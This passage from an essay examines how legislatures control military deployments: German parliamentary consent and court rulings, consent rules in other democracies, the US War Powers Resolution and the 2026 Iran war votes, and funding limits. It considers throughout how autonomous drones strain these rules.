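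The Federal Constitutional Court's *On the scope of the requirement of parliamentary approval for deployments* (2015) rejected the minister's argument but still ruled against the Greens. The judges held that the flight was an armed deployment, whatever its purpose or size. But it had ended before the Bundestag could have voted, so they saw no sense in a vote that could not change anything. In such cases the government must give the whole Bundestag a prompt report, normally in writing. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) also found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights by not sending it planning documents for an EU naval operation early enough.

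A drone attack can easily be shorter than that evacuation. If the operation is over in an afternoon, the German rule provides review afterwards instead of prior authorization. A government could not skip the vote just by planning a short strike, because the exception requires imminent danger and judges can check whether there was any. But they would do so years later, relying mostly on evidence the government wrote.

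### More than seventy approvals and no refusals

From 2005 to 2013 the Bundestag approved more than 70 requests to send troops abroad or keep them there, according to *Parlamentsarmee und Bündnisfähigkeit* (Brose, 2013). The Bundestag is not known to have refused a government request in those years or since.

The Bundestag can look like a rubber stamp because the chancellor depends on the support of a majority of its members, who usually want the government to succeed. Chancellors can also make dissent riskier. In November 2001 Schröder tied the vote on joining the war in Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government and won by 336 to 326. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, an article on that vote, argues that the maneuver destroyed a strong majority for the mission and denied the country a serious debate. Opposition members who favored the deployment had to vote against it or support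 a chancellor they wanted to replace.

Another explanation is that governments ask only for what will pass. A chancellor who expects to lose a vote drops the plan, or asks for fewer soldiers in a safer place. Wagner (2017), in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions*, called the Bundestag the "world champion" of such control. Since the Bundestag never rejects a request, that description makes little sense unless its power influences governments before the vote.

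Counting refusals cannot decide between these readings, because both predict none. Evidence of plans that a cabinet shelved for fear of the Bundestag would help, but cabinets rarely publish it. The AWACS flights and the Libyan rescue suggest that a government may also avoid an awkward vote by insisting that the mission doesn't need one. The Constitutional Court contradicted the government both times. Who decides what counts as a deployment may therefore matter more than the vote itself, and the same would be true of a rule that depended on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

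### Consent rules in other democracies

Wagner lists Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey among the other countries whose parliaments can veto deployments. Large military powers tend to have weaker rules.

| Country | Rule | If parliament has not voted |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Consent beforehand, or promptly afterwards in emergencies | Troops stay home |
| Spain | Consent of the lower house for missions not directly tied to defending the country or its national interest, or ratification afterwards if urgent | Troops stay home |
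| Japan | Consent beforehand, without exception, for supporting foreign forces in international peace operations; an emergency exception for defending Japan | Troops stay home |
| Netherlands | The government informs parliament beforehand | Troops may go |
| France | Notice within three days, and a vote if the operation lasts more than four months | Troops may stay for four months |
| Britain | A custom of debating first, with no statute | Troops may go |

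The Dutch constitution entitles parliament to information about these missions but gives it no formal veto. In practice, the government's letter starts a debate, and cabinets want broad support before they send anyone. In 2010 the governing coalition collapsed over whether to extend the Dutch mission in Afghanistan, and the troops came home that summer. A parliamentary system can stop a mission without a consent law if a governing party is willing to bring down the government over it.

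The four months that France allows before a vote are long by the standards of AI-assisted war. Airwars counted roughly 17,000 targets in 40 days of the Iran campaign, a third of that time. A French president could fight and finish a war on that scale without a vote. Spain's exemption for the national interest also gives a government some room to argue that a mission doesn't need parliament's consent.

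Turkey shows that a consent rule can stop a major military operation. On 1 March 2003 its parliament voted on whether to let American troops use the country to invade northern Iraq. The governing party had proposed the motion and held nearly two-thirds of the seats. The motion received 264 votes in favor and 250 against, with 19 abstentions. It fell three votes short because it needed a majority of all 533 members present, including those who abstained. According to the Constitutional Court's account in the AWACS case, the vote prevented a ground offensive from Turkey. The Americans still invaded from the south, and Turkey opened its airspace to them.

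Britain's House of Commons has no legal power over deployments, which the government orders under powers inherited from the Crown. Tony Blair still asked the House to support the invasion of Iraq on 18 March 2003, with troops already in place, and won by 412 to 149. After a chemical attack near Damascus, David Cameron asked the House on 29 August 2013 to support military action against Syria in principle, and lost by 285 to 272. He said he would respect the result, and British forces did not intervene.

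In 2013 David Cameron obeyed a Commons vote against military action in Syria, although it did not bind him. In April 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without asking the Commons first, explaining that speed and secrecy had made a vote impractical. The custom of consulting the Commons seems to work when the prime minister wants it to. Still, the 2013 defeat shows that parliaments do not always approve military action, since MPs on the government's own side joined the opposition in voting against it.

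### Do parliamentary war powers keep countries out of wars?

Political scientists use the term "parliamentary peace" for the idea that parliamentary war powers restrain the use of force. The 2003 Iraq war is the favorite test, because democracies with similar alliances made different choices about it. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall compared European states in *Bringing Democracy Back In* (2015) and found that those with strong parliamentary war powers generally took a smaller part in the war.

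Patrick Mello's *Parliamentary Peace or Partisan Politics?* (2012) found that right-of-center governments joined the war where neither a parliamentary veto nor a constitutional restriction prevented it. Where parliament had a veto, the outcome depended on what its members wanted. This fits the Turkish case, in which many members of the governing party opposed the plan, and the German votes that passed easily.

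Neither result proves that the rules cause restraint, because countries that dislike fighting may also be the ones that write strict consent rules. Wagner traces the Bundestag's powers to Germany's militarist past and later efforts to restrict the use of force, and the same history could have kept Germany out of wars without any vote. The invasion of Iraq is also only one war, and it was unusually unpopular in Europe.

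Mello's finding seems safer to build on. A consent rule lets a legislature stop a war it already opposes, but doesn't make it more likely to oppose one. That has some value for autonomous forces, because the coup scenarios assume a leader whom many people would refuse if they could. But none of this research measures whether a parliament could stop a leader from using force against his own country, and the German rule covers only deployments abroad.

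### When the law counts soldiers and the force has none

Under the 2005 Act, a deployment exists if "soldiers of the Bundeswehr" are involved in armed operations or are expected to be. The request for parliament's consent must state how many soldiers may go. Neither provision addresses a force that consists mostly of machines.

Suppose the 300 drones guarding a strait were German, with 40 technicians on a ship to launch and repair them. The mandate would set a ceiling of 40 soldiers. The government could replace the 300 drones with 3,000 without exceeding it, if the same technicians could handle them. Counting soldiers was a reasonable way to measure a force when each soldier could fire one rifle, but it would be a very poor measure of this force's size.

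A small headcount could also help a government use the shortcut for minor missions, under which silence counts as consent. The Act requires that the mission involve few soldiers, be clearly of minor importance and not amount to taking part in a war. Deploying armed drones to a contested strait would easily meet the first condition but should fail the second. One parliamentary group could force a vote anyway, so this is probably a smaller problem than the ceiling.

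A government might go further and argue that no soldier is involved, because the drones choose their own targets and the crew sits in a barracks in Germany. The AWACS judgment makes that argument hard to win. In it, the Constitutional Court treated people who feed information to weapons or direct them as involved, and refused to assess the parts of an integrated military system separately. The Court has also held that a statute cannot bindingly define "deployment", a constitutional term, so the Act's focus on soldiers need not settle the matter.

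Another passage, on NATO's air defense procedures, fits autonomous weapons better than anything in the Act. The judges considered procedures that politicians can no longer influence once they have started, so that the use of force "effectively proceeds automatically." Starting such procedures crosses the decisive threshold, so the Bundestag must consent beforehand. By the same reasoning, it would have to vote before anyone activates the drones with permission to fire, rather than when the first boat approaches. The court does not seem to have ruled on an unmanned force, so this is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

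Autonomous weapons may change the politics of consent more than the law. The AWACS judgment says force needs parliament's consent because it endangers the lives of German soldiers and can escalate into a larger war. Autonomous weapons mostly remove the first danger and leave the second. Members of parliament answer to the families of soldiers in their districts, and a mission that puts none of those soldiers at risk would be easier to approve and to ignore. Consent could become a formality even if the courts applied the rule strictly.

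The legislature could easily solve the drafting problem. A request must already describe the force's capabilities, so an amendment to the Act could require it to also state the maximum number of weapons and whether they select their own targets. For now, Germany's drone units still include soldiers who can be counted. The Bundeswehr is setting up a drone regiment of up to 600 soldiers (ntv, *Bundeswehr stellt Drohnenregiment auf*, 2026).

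### The budget committee and the attack drones

German lawmakers have recently approved drone purchases more often than missions that use drones. The finance ministry submits military contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, and in 2026 these included contracts for loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target.

The committee at first pushed for the purchase. In a resolution on the 2025 budget, it set aside up to €150 million to equip Germany's new brigade in Lithuania with loitering munitions and an "AI-optimised" reconnaissance network, according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr's 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*. It wanted the contract signed that year and deliveries to start in 2026.

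The committee became more cautious when the first contracts reached it in February 2026. On 25 February it approved €268 million each for two start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence, according to C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). Further purchases required the drones to prove technically mature and lawmakers to agree again. The committee limited each contract to €1 billion and must approve any order above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The defense ministry had asked for a much larger framework, according to DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026).

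In April the committee approved a third supplier, Rheinmetall. The first order was worth about €298 million "if quality standards are met", a committee member told the news agency AFP (BSS, *Rheinmetall wins deal to supply attack drones to German military*, 2026). The full framework could reach almost €2.4 billion, according to Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*. The committee has since usually attached such conditions to large purchases, according to *Germany's Defence Procurement*, from the defense newsletter Grosswald.

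This is real control, of a kind the Bundestag seldom exercises over missions. The committee cut a request, attached conditions and required the ministry to return before spending more. But the reported conditions concern price, quantity and technical maturity. A spending limit would not require the committee to review a contract again if a software update later allowed the drones to choose their own targets.

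It is also unclear how autonomous these drones are. DW described weapons that hover until an operator orders an attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms if the operator also picks the target, but Rheinmetall (2026) calls its FV-014 an "autonomous" reconnaissance and strike drone. Knauth's *Pistorius: Qualifizierung der Kamikazedrohnen steht bevor* (2026) reported that on 29 October Defense Minister Boris Pistorius expected technical qualification to be complete within a few weeks, with warhead testing still under way. Euronews' *Bundeswehr testet Kamikaze-Drohnen und KI-Zielsoftware in Litauen* (2026) reported that the Bundeswehr was testing attack drones and AI targeting software in Lithuania in November.

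The brigade is due to receive its drones from 2027. Under the Constitutional Court's test, keeping them at a base in an allied country in peacetime probably needs no mandate, because nobody concretely expects the soldiers there to fight. If Russia began massing troops across the border, the government would have to ask the Bundestag for a mandate before NATO's preparations became automatic, or invoke imminent danger and ask afterwards.

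## Letting the legislature end a war: the War Powers Resolution

Germany's parliament must approve a deployment before troops leave, but American law lets the president send them first and gives Congress two ways to stop the fighting afterwards. Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) near the end of the Vietnam War, overriding President Richard Nixon's veto by 284 votes to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate. The law sets a 60-day deadline, after which a war must end unless Congress has approved it. It also gives Congress a termination power to order the troops out sooner. In June 2026 both houses voted to use the termination power for the first time, to end the war in Iran, but the war continued.

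### What the 1973 law requires

Section 2 states Congress's view that a president may act alone only to respond to an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces, and that any other use of force needs a declaration of war or a specific law.

Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The law doesn't define consultation, and presidents have often done no more than brief a few congressional leaders shortly before an attack.

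Section 4 requires a written report to both houses within 48 hours, covering the reasons for the deployment, its legal basis, and its likely scope and duration. The president must report when forces:

- enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters equipped for combat, except for supply, replacement, repair or training;
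- substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

The 60-day limit in section 5(b) applies only to actual or imminent hostilities. It runs from the date the president's report to Congress was submitted or due, whichever is earlier. After 60 days, the president must end the fighting unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, or extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. A president who certifies that the troops need more time to leave safely gets up to 30 more days.

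If Congress does nothing, the war has to end. A rule requiring prior authorization has the same default, but it applies from the start instead of after two months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the 60 days mainly give Congress time to authorize a war that nobody has authorized yet. Some people read the law as permission to fight anyone for 60 days, but the paper notes that this reading fits poorly with section 2 and with a clause in section 8 under which the law grants the president no new power.

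Under Section 5(c), if American forces are in hostilities abroad without authorization, the president must remove them whenever Congress so directs by concurrent resolution, a measure that both houses pass but do not send to the president. As Congress wrote the law, simple majorities in both houses could end an unauthorized war at any time without a presidential veto.

Sections 6 and 7 set expedited procedures. A committee has 15 days to report a concurrent resolution, and the chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber follows the same timetable. Section 8 bars inferring an authorization for war from a spending bill or treaty that doesn't expressly give one. Under section 9, the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part.

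### How *Chadha* gave the president a veto

*INS v. Chadha* was an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and immigration officials agreed to let him remain. A statute allowed either house of Congress to overrule such decisions by itself, and in 1975 the House did so. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down this kind of "legislative veto". It held that Congress can change the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto.

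A concurrent resolution under section 5(c) does not go to the president. Anderson (2026) wrote in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that, according to conventional wisdom, *Chadha* makes section 5(c) unconstitutional too, although nobody has litigated the question.

Later in 1983 Congress wrote a substitute that lets a senator force a vote on a joint resolution to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities. A joint resolution does go to the president. Ten days after someone introduces the resolution, any senator can move to take it out of committee, and a simple majority can then bring it to the floor without a filibuster.

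The House gained no such procedure for joint resolutions, so its leaders can keep one in committee. Section 7 still helps members force a vote on a concurrent resolution. Opponents of a war therefore usually bring concurrent resolutions in the House and joint resolutions in the Senate. As a result, majorities in both chambers can vote to end the same war without either measure becoming law.

The veto is a bigger obstacle to ending a war than the mismatch between chambers. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president can therefore keep a war going with the support of 34 senators, even if the other 66 and the entire House want it to end. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* calls this a complete inversion of the constitutional design, which requires a majority of Congress to start a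 war.

The veto is much less of an obstacle when the president needs Congress's approval in advance than when Congress tries to take away something the president already has. Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, for example, a president who wants an autonomous weapon has no reason to veto the resolution that permits it.

### The record from Lebanon to Iran in 2020

| Conflict | Proposal | Votes | Result |
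|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1983 | Authorize Marines for 18 months | House 270–161, Senate 54–46 | Became law |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Withdraw forces | House 139–290 | Failed |
| | Declare war | House 2–427 | Failed |
| | Endorse the air campaign | House 213–213 (the Senate had approved it 58–41) | Failed |
| Libya, 2011 | Withdraw forces | House 148–265 | Failed |
| | Authorize the operation for a year | House 123–295 | Failed |
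| Yemen, 2019 | End support for the Saudi-led war | Senate 54–46, House 247–175 | President Trump's veto stood after a 53–45 Senate vote |
| Iran, 2020 | Remove forces from hostilities | Senate 55–45, House 227–186 | President Trump's veto stood after a 49–44 Senate vote |

The law has come closest to working as intended in Lebanon. President Reagan had not reported that the Marines there were in hostilities, so Congress decided that the law's clock had started on 29 August 1983, when the Marines came under deadly fire. It then authorized them to stay for 18 months. Eleven days after Reagan signed the authorization, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut. Reagan withdrew the Marines within a few months, long before his authority ran out.

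During the Kosovo war, the House refused on a single day to order a withdrawal, declare war or endorse the bombing. The air campaign lasted 78 days, past the 60-day limit. Justice Department lawyers later argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it, although section 8 says a spending bill does not count as authorization unless it says so. Because the resolution requires forces to withdraw unless Congress authorizes them to stay, the deadlock in Congress should have ended the war, but no one enforced the requirement.

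The Yemen and Iran resolutions had majorities in both houses and still failed. In December 2018 the Senate had passed a Yemen resolution, the first to pass the full Senate under the 1983 procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Anderson points out that the same coalition did later write limits on some activities in Yemen into annual defense legislation, which Trump accepted because he needed the rest of the bill.

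Before 2026 the House also passed three concurrent resolutions under section 5(c), on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020. All three stalled in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Congress enacted a limited authorization for Somalia the day after the House vote. The committee apparently ignored the other two resolutions because they used a verb other than "remove," the word in section 5(c).

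### When nobody on the American side can get hurt

The 60-day clock depends on the word "hostilities," which the law does not define. The House committee that drafted the law said in its report that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear danger of fighting.

In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, under which hostilities meant that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces." Imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to American forces from enemy fire. Both definitions depend on an enemy who can shoot back, which matters if one side is fighting with machines.

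President Obama relied on a similar idea in Libya. American forces began bombing in March 2011 as part of an international campaign that NATO soon took over, and the 60 days ran out in May. The administration had reported the operation to Congress as hostilities, but now argued that it no longer qualified. According to Just Security, the argument combined four factors:

- The mission was limited, and American forces mostly supported NATO allies.
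- American forces faced little danger, since there were no ground troops and no effective threat to the aircraft.
- The absence of ground troops also made escalation unlikely.
- The means were modest, consisting of strikes on air defenses and a limited number of strikes by Predator drones.

Obama's position that the Libyan operations were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution had some basis. Congress wrote the law after some 58,000 Americans had died in Vietnam, and its members were worried about presidents sending soldiers into open-ended fighting. Libya did not look much like Vietnam. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles legal questions inside the executive branch, disagreed with Obama. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under the Democrat John Kerry, approved a text declaring that the operations, including the drone strikes, were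 hostilities, but the full Senate never passed it.

The Trump administration relied on a simpler version of the argument in 2025. That September the military began bombing boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. As the 60 days ran out in early November, a senior official told the *Washington Post* that even on its broadest reading, the law applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from distant ships had carried out most of the strikes, so the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, reportedly gave lawmakers the same view. The strikes continued without authorization from Congress.

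Just Security found an inconsistency in this. The administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September, and only the rule about hostilities could have required that report, because the boats were in international waters and the strikes did not enlarge a force stationed in a foreign country.

The change from Obama's argument to Trump's matters more than the inconsistency. Obama's lawyers needed all four factors, including a small mission and a low risk of escalation. The official who defended the boat strikes relied mainly on the safety of American personnel. By that reasoning, even a very large bombing campaign might not count as hostilities if the United States risked only machines.

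The 300 armed drones in the earlier example, guarding a strait and launched from a ship beyond any enemy's reach, could sink fast boats for a year without starting the clock, and so could 3,000. The drones would not have to be autonomous, since the boat strikes used remotely piloted aircraft. But autonomy would let a president fight this way on a much larger scale, because a fleet would no longer need a pilot for every aircraft.

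The argument that drones can't be in hostilities can also keep Congress from voting. The expedited procedures cover only forces "engaged in hostilities." In January 2026 the Senate ruled 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance casting the deciding vote, that a resolution on Venezuela did not qualify because no hostilities were under way. If the argument about drones prevails, opponents of a drone war could lose both the 60-day limit and the procedures that let them avoid a filibuster.

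There are good replies to these arguments. The 1973 committee report defines hostilities by the danger of armed conflict, not by who is in danger, and a country whose boats are attacked may well retaliate against American bases or shipping. A 2023 amendment also helps Congress find out what is happening by requiring the president to report any incident in which the armed forces take part in an attack, whether offensive or defensive. But such a report doesn't start the 60-day clock.

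In the AWACS case, German judges counted even unarmed radar crews as involved in armed conflict. U.S. presidents have mostly decided for themselves what counts as hostilities, because American courts have rarely agreed to hear the question.

Congress could close the gap by defining hostilities. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that defined them as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, expressly including force used remotely or intermittently. That wording would cover the boat strikes and probably an autonomous fleet, though it would be safer to add that machines count as part of the armed forces. The bill never passed. Just Security also favors a statutory definition, along with a much shorter deadline, but expects that broad reform would have to overcome a veto.

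### The Iran war and the 60-day clock

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. On 7 April he announced a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April, and six days later a destroyer disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire and Marines seized it.

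On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire with Iran since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated." The same day he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." Three days later the military began Project Freedom, which used 15,000 service members to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats almost at once. Trump suspended the operation on 6 May, but the two sides kept exchanging fire.

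Earlier presidents had also stopped and restarted the clock. Reagan treated the fighting with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as a series of incidents and reported them separately, so each report could start a new clock. Biden did much the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing." The Trump administration, by contrast, did not publicly file new reports for the blockade or for the fighting in May.

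The War Powers Resolution also applies when hostilities are imminent, and the administration's position fails even under the executive branch's own 1975 definition, which counts a serious risk of hostile fire as imminent hostilities. Anderson (2026) argued in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the threat to American forces had plainly persisted since February and that a blockade works only by threatening force. The administration's argument does have some merit, because a president near the deadline would have less reason to agree to a ceasefire if it could never stop the clock.

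Trump also called the 60-day limit "totally unconstitutional," but did not make that argument in the letter. The Justice Department had accepted in 1980 that Congress may set such a limit. The dispute over the limit was therefore mainly about facts and definitions, and a president who decides both himself faces little pressure to concede.

### The votes of 2026

By mid-May the Senate had rejected seven joint resolutions on the war, and a concurrent resolution had failed in the House on a tie. A few members then changed their minds because the war was unpopular and the deadline had been missed. On 19 May the Senate voted to take a joint resolution out of committee. On 20 May House leaders postponed a vote, apparently because they expected to lose it. The vote was held two weeks later, and they lost.

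| Date | Chamber | Measure | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | Take S.J.Res. 185 out of committee | 50–47 | Passed |
| 3 June | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | 215–208 | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | 50–48 | Passed |
| 24 June | Senate | A nearly identical measure | 47–50, one present | Failed |
| 23 July | House | H.Con.Res. 89 | 214–208 | Passed |
| 15 September | House | H.Con.Res. 93 | 220–204 | Passed |
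| 24 September | Senate | Another measure | 49–50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93 | 48–51 | Failed |

The Senate's vote on 23 June made H.Con.Res. 86 the first resolution of its kind to pass both chambers since 1973, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). A White House official responded that the measure had no force of law and had passed only because two Republican senators were absent. The White House also maintained, in a statement in ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), that hostilities had ended on 7 April, so there were none to remove forces from.

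The Senate majority lasted one day. Trump berated Republican senators at a lunch on 24 June, and that night the Senate rejected a nearly identical measure after two of them changed their votes (PBS News, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*, 2026). The rejection did not undo H.Con.Res. 86, which both houses had already adopted.

By late July the war had escalated again. The House passed a second resolution days after four American troops in the Middle East were killed (Roll Call, *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House*, 2026), but the Senate rejected a similar measure (Newsday, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). The House passed a third resolution in September. No resolution had yet reached the president's desk, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war had cost more than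 $38 billion up to 1 August (ABC13 Houston, *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war*, 2026). The Senate's next attempt, on 24 September, failed by one vote (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*).

Section 7 required the Senate to vote on the House's September resolution within about 18 days, unless it chose another schedule by a recorded vote, but the Senate took 65 days. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*, this was the Senate's first major vote on the war since Republicans suffered heavy losses in the midterm elections. The resolution still failed. In Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026), Senator Tim Kaine argued that the president had never complied with the resolution Congress adopted in June.

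The delay shows a weakness in the drafting of Section 7, which says that a committee "shall" report a resolution but not what happens if it doesn't. The 1983 procedure for joint resolutions is better designed because it lets any senator make a motion in that case.

### Does section 5(c) bind the president?

Those who think H.Con.Res. 86 does not bind the president consider *Chadha* decisive. The resolution directed the president to act, and under *Chadha* Congress cannot impose a legal duty on the executive with a measure that never goes to the president. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, has gone further and argued that the whole War Powers Resolution is unconstitutional, according to ABC News (2026). That law protects the power of the chamber he leads.

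The advocacy group Demand Progress, which campaigned to enforce the resolution, argued the opposite in August in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*. In the immigration case, one house tried to take back a particular use of a power that Congress had given the executive. The War Powers Resolution gave the president no power to start wars, because the Constitution leaves that decision to Congress. On this view, a concurrent resolution only enforces an existing limit. Lester Wolff, a cosponsor of the law, argued during the 1973 debate that "the Constitution is binding and the president is bound by the Constitution." Demand Progress also cites the scholars Louis Fisher and John Hart Ely and stresses that no court has ever held section 5(c) invalid.

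Both houses acted here, while only one did in *Chadha*, but that difference doesn't help much. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling against a legislative veto that required both houses.

The better argument, about who had the power in the first place, oddly seems to imply that section 5(c) binds the president only in wars that were already unlawful. If the war was illegal from the start, the president already had a duty to end it, and the concurrent resolution adds only a formal finding. If the president did have the power to fight, for example to repel an attack, then an order to stop would change his legal position, and *Chadha* requires Congress to present such an order to him. Somebody would still have to decide which wars were unlawful.

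Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the June resolution, wants the House to take that question to court. A concurrent resolution may carry more weight with a judge than it did with the White House.

### What a resolution can do without the force of law

Anderson argues that a concurrent resolution can weaken the president's legal case even if it doesn't bind him. Executive branch lawyers defend unauthorized wars partly by arguing that presidents have often used force without asking Congress, and that Congress went along with it. A resolution adopted by both houses is good evidence that Congress is not going along this time. The same lawyers have cited nonbinding resolutions that supported a president's use of force, so they would have a hard time dismissing ones that oppose it. Under the framework from *Youngstown*, a 1952 Supreme Court case, a president's power is also weakest when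 he acts against the will of Congress. Some judges have suggested that they would be more willing to hear a case about war if the branches were in open conflict.

In early June, while H.Con.Res. 86 was before the Senate, Anderson suggested that Congress could strengthen it by adding a finding that the war violated the 60-day limit, guaranteeing votes on related amendments to the defense bill, or authorizing a lawsuit in Congress's own name. The Senate might have ruled some of these changes out of order, and any change would have needed the House's agreement. Congress adopted none of them. U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) is a single sentence that directs the president to remove the forces, except those needed to defend the United States, an ally or a partner from imminent attack.

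Its value as evidence also depends on what Congress did next. Government lawyers could point out that the Senate rejected a nearly identical measure the following night and another in November. Opponents of the war could answer that the House voted against it three times, by margins of seven, six and sixteen votes. Anderson's argument would be much stronger if both chambers had kept voting the same way.

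The exception for imminent attack would be a particular problem with autonomous forces. Drones that guard an ally's tankers and fire only on boats that come too close could fit it almost perfectly, since every shot would respond to an apparent attack. The resolution is meant to limit such defensive missions by requiring the president to obey the 60-day clock. But if force that puts no soldiers at risk does not count as "hostilities," the clock would never start and the drones could stay.

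## Limiting military operations through the budget

Supporters of the June resolution turned to the budget after it failed to stop the war in Iran. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, called the power of the purse "our last leverage point" in MS NOW's *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump’s Iran war* (2026). The Constitution requires a law to appropriate any money spent from the Treasury, and it forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. So if Congress doesn't act, the president has no money to spend, and vetoing a spending bill doesn't change that.

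This default is strong only for the defense budget as a whole. The House Appropriations Committee's *H. R. 9495* (2026), the House version of the fiscal 2027 defense spending bill, gives the Navy and Marine Corps $81.7 billion for operation and maintenance in one sentence. A president can use a lump sum like that for peacetime patrols or for a war. To stop one war, Congress has to write a specific limit into law, and the president can veto that. Members therefore try to put the limit in a bill the president needs more than the war.

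### Writing and enforcing a spending limit

A spending restriction usually begins with the words "none of the funds". The next few words matter most because they determine which money the restriction covers. The House bill contains dozens of these restrictions, on such things as anchor chain, ball bearings and American flags.

| Wording in the House bill | What it restricts | Money it reaches |
|---|---|---|
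| "None of the funds in this Act" | Foreign-made supercomputers | This bill only |
| "this or any other Act, including prior year Acts" | Uses of a modernization account | Old and new appropriations |
| "available to the department from any source" | Off-base buildings for defense research centers | Gifts and other outside money too |

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend money before Congress appropriates it or to spend more than Congress appropriated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, treats spending on a purpose barred by a "none of the funds" clause as a violation, since the amount available for that purpose is zero. Agencies must report violations to the president and Congress. An official who breaks the law can lose their job, and one who does so knowingly and willfully can go to prison for up to two years.

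The War Powers Resolution has no such penalties. The Antideficiency Act gives a budget officer a personal reason to refuse an illegal payment, so it relies on human reluctance, roughly as armies do. But prosecutors, who work for the president, have apparently never charged anyone under it. In 2014 the GAO found that the Pentagon had broken the act by spending $988,400 to move five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo to Qatar, in exchange for a captured American soldier, without notifying Congress as a spending law required. The Pentagon disagreed, and no one faced charges.

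### Cambodia and Somalia

President Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia at the end of April 1970. Senators John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, and Frank Church, a Democrat, proposed cutting off money for keeping them there after 30 June, Nixon's deadline for withdrawing them. The Senate passed the proposal by 58 votes to 37 on 30 June, but the House rejected it. A narrower version, which became law in January 1971, barred money for American ground combat troops and military advisers in Cambodia.

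The Cooper-Church ban on ground troops in Cambodia was obeyed, partly because Nixon had already withdrawn the troops and sending them back would have been hard to hide. But the ban did not cover aircraft, and the bombing of Cambodia continued for another two and a half years. A modern limit that mentioned only troops would not cover drones either.

By the spring of 1973 the United States had signed a peace agreement with North Vietnam and withdrawn its combat troops from Vietnam, but it was still bombing Cambodia. In June Congress passed a spending bill that would have ended the bombing immediately. Nixon vetoed it on 27 June, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. But much of the government would run out of money when the fiscal year ended on 30 June, and the Senate's leaders threatened to attach the ban to one essential bill after another. Nixon agreed to a ban that would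 take effect on 15 August, and signed it on 1 July. A lawsuit to stop the bombing sooner failed, and the bombing ended on the agreed day.

The funding ban's wording left little room for evasion. It covered money "herein or heretofore appropriated", so the Pentagon could not keep fighting with old funds. It also barred combat in, over or from off the shores of Cambodia, Laos, and North and South Vietnam. Bombing raids are hard to conceal for long, and the Watergate scandal had weakened Nixon. Even so, Congress had to accept six more weeks of a bombing campaign that majorities in both houses wanted to end immediately.

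The operation in Somalia was easier to limit. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton promised to bring the force home by 31 March 1994. That November, Congress passed a limited authorization that barred spending on the operation after Clinton's date unless Congress agreed to an extension, with an exception for a small force to protect diplomats. The troops left a few days early. This is weak evidence that Congress can force a withdrawal, because Clinton had already chosen to leave, but the law did mean that he could not extend the operation on his own.

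### How the Reagan administration got round the Boland amendments

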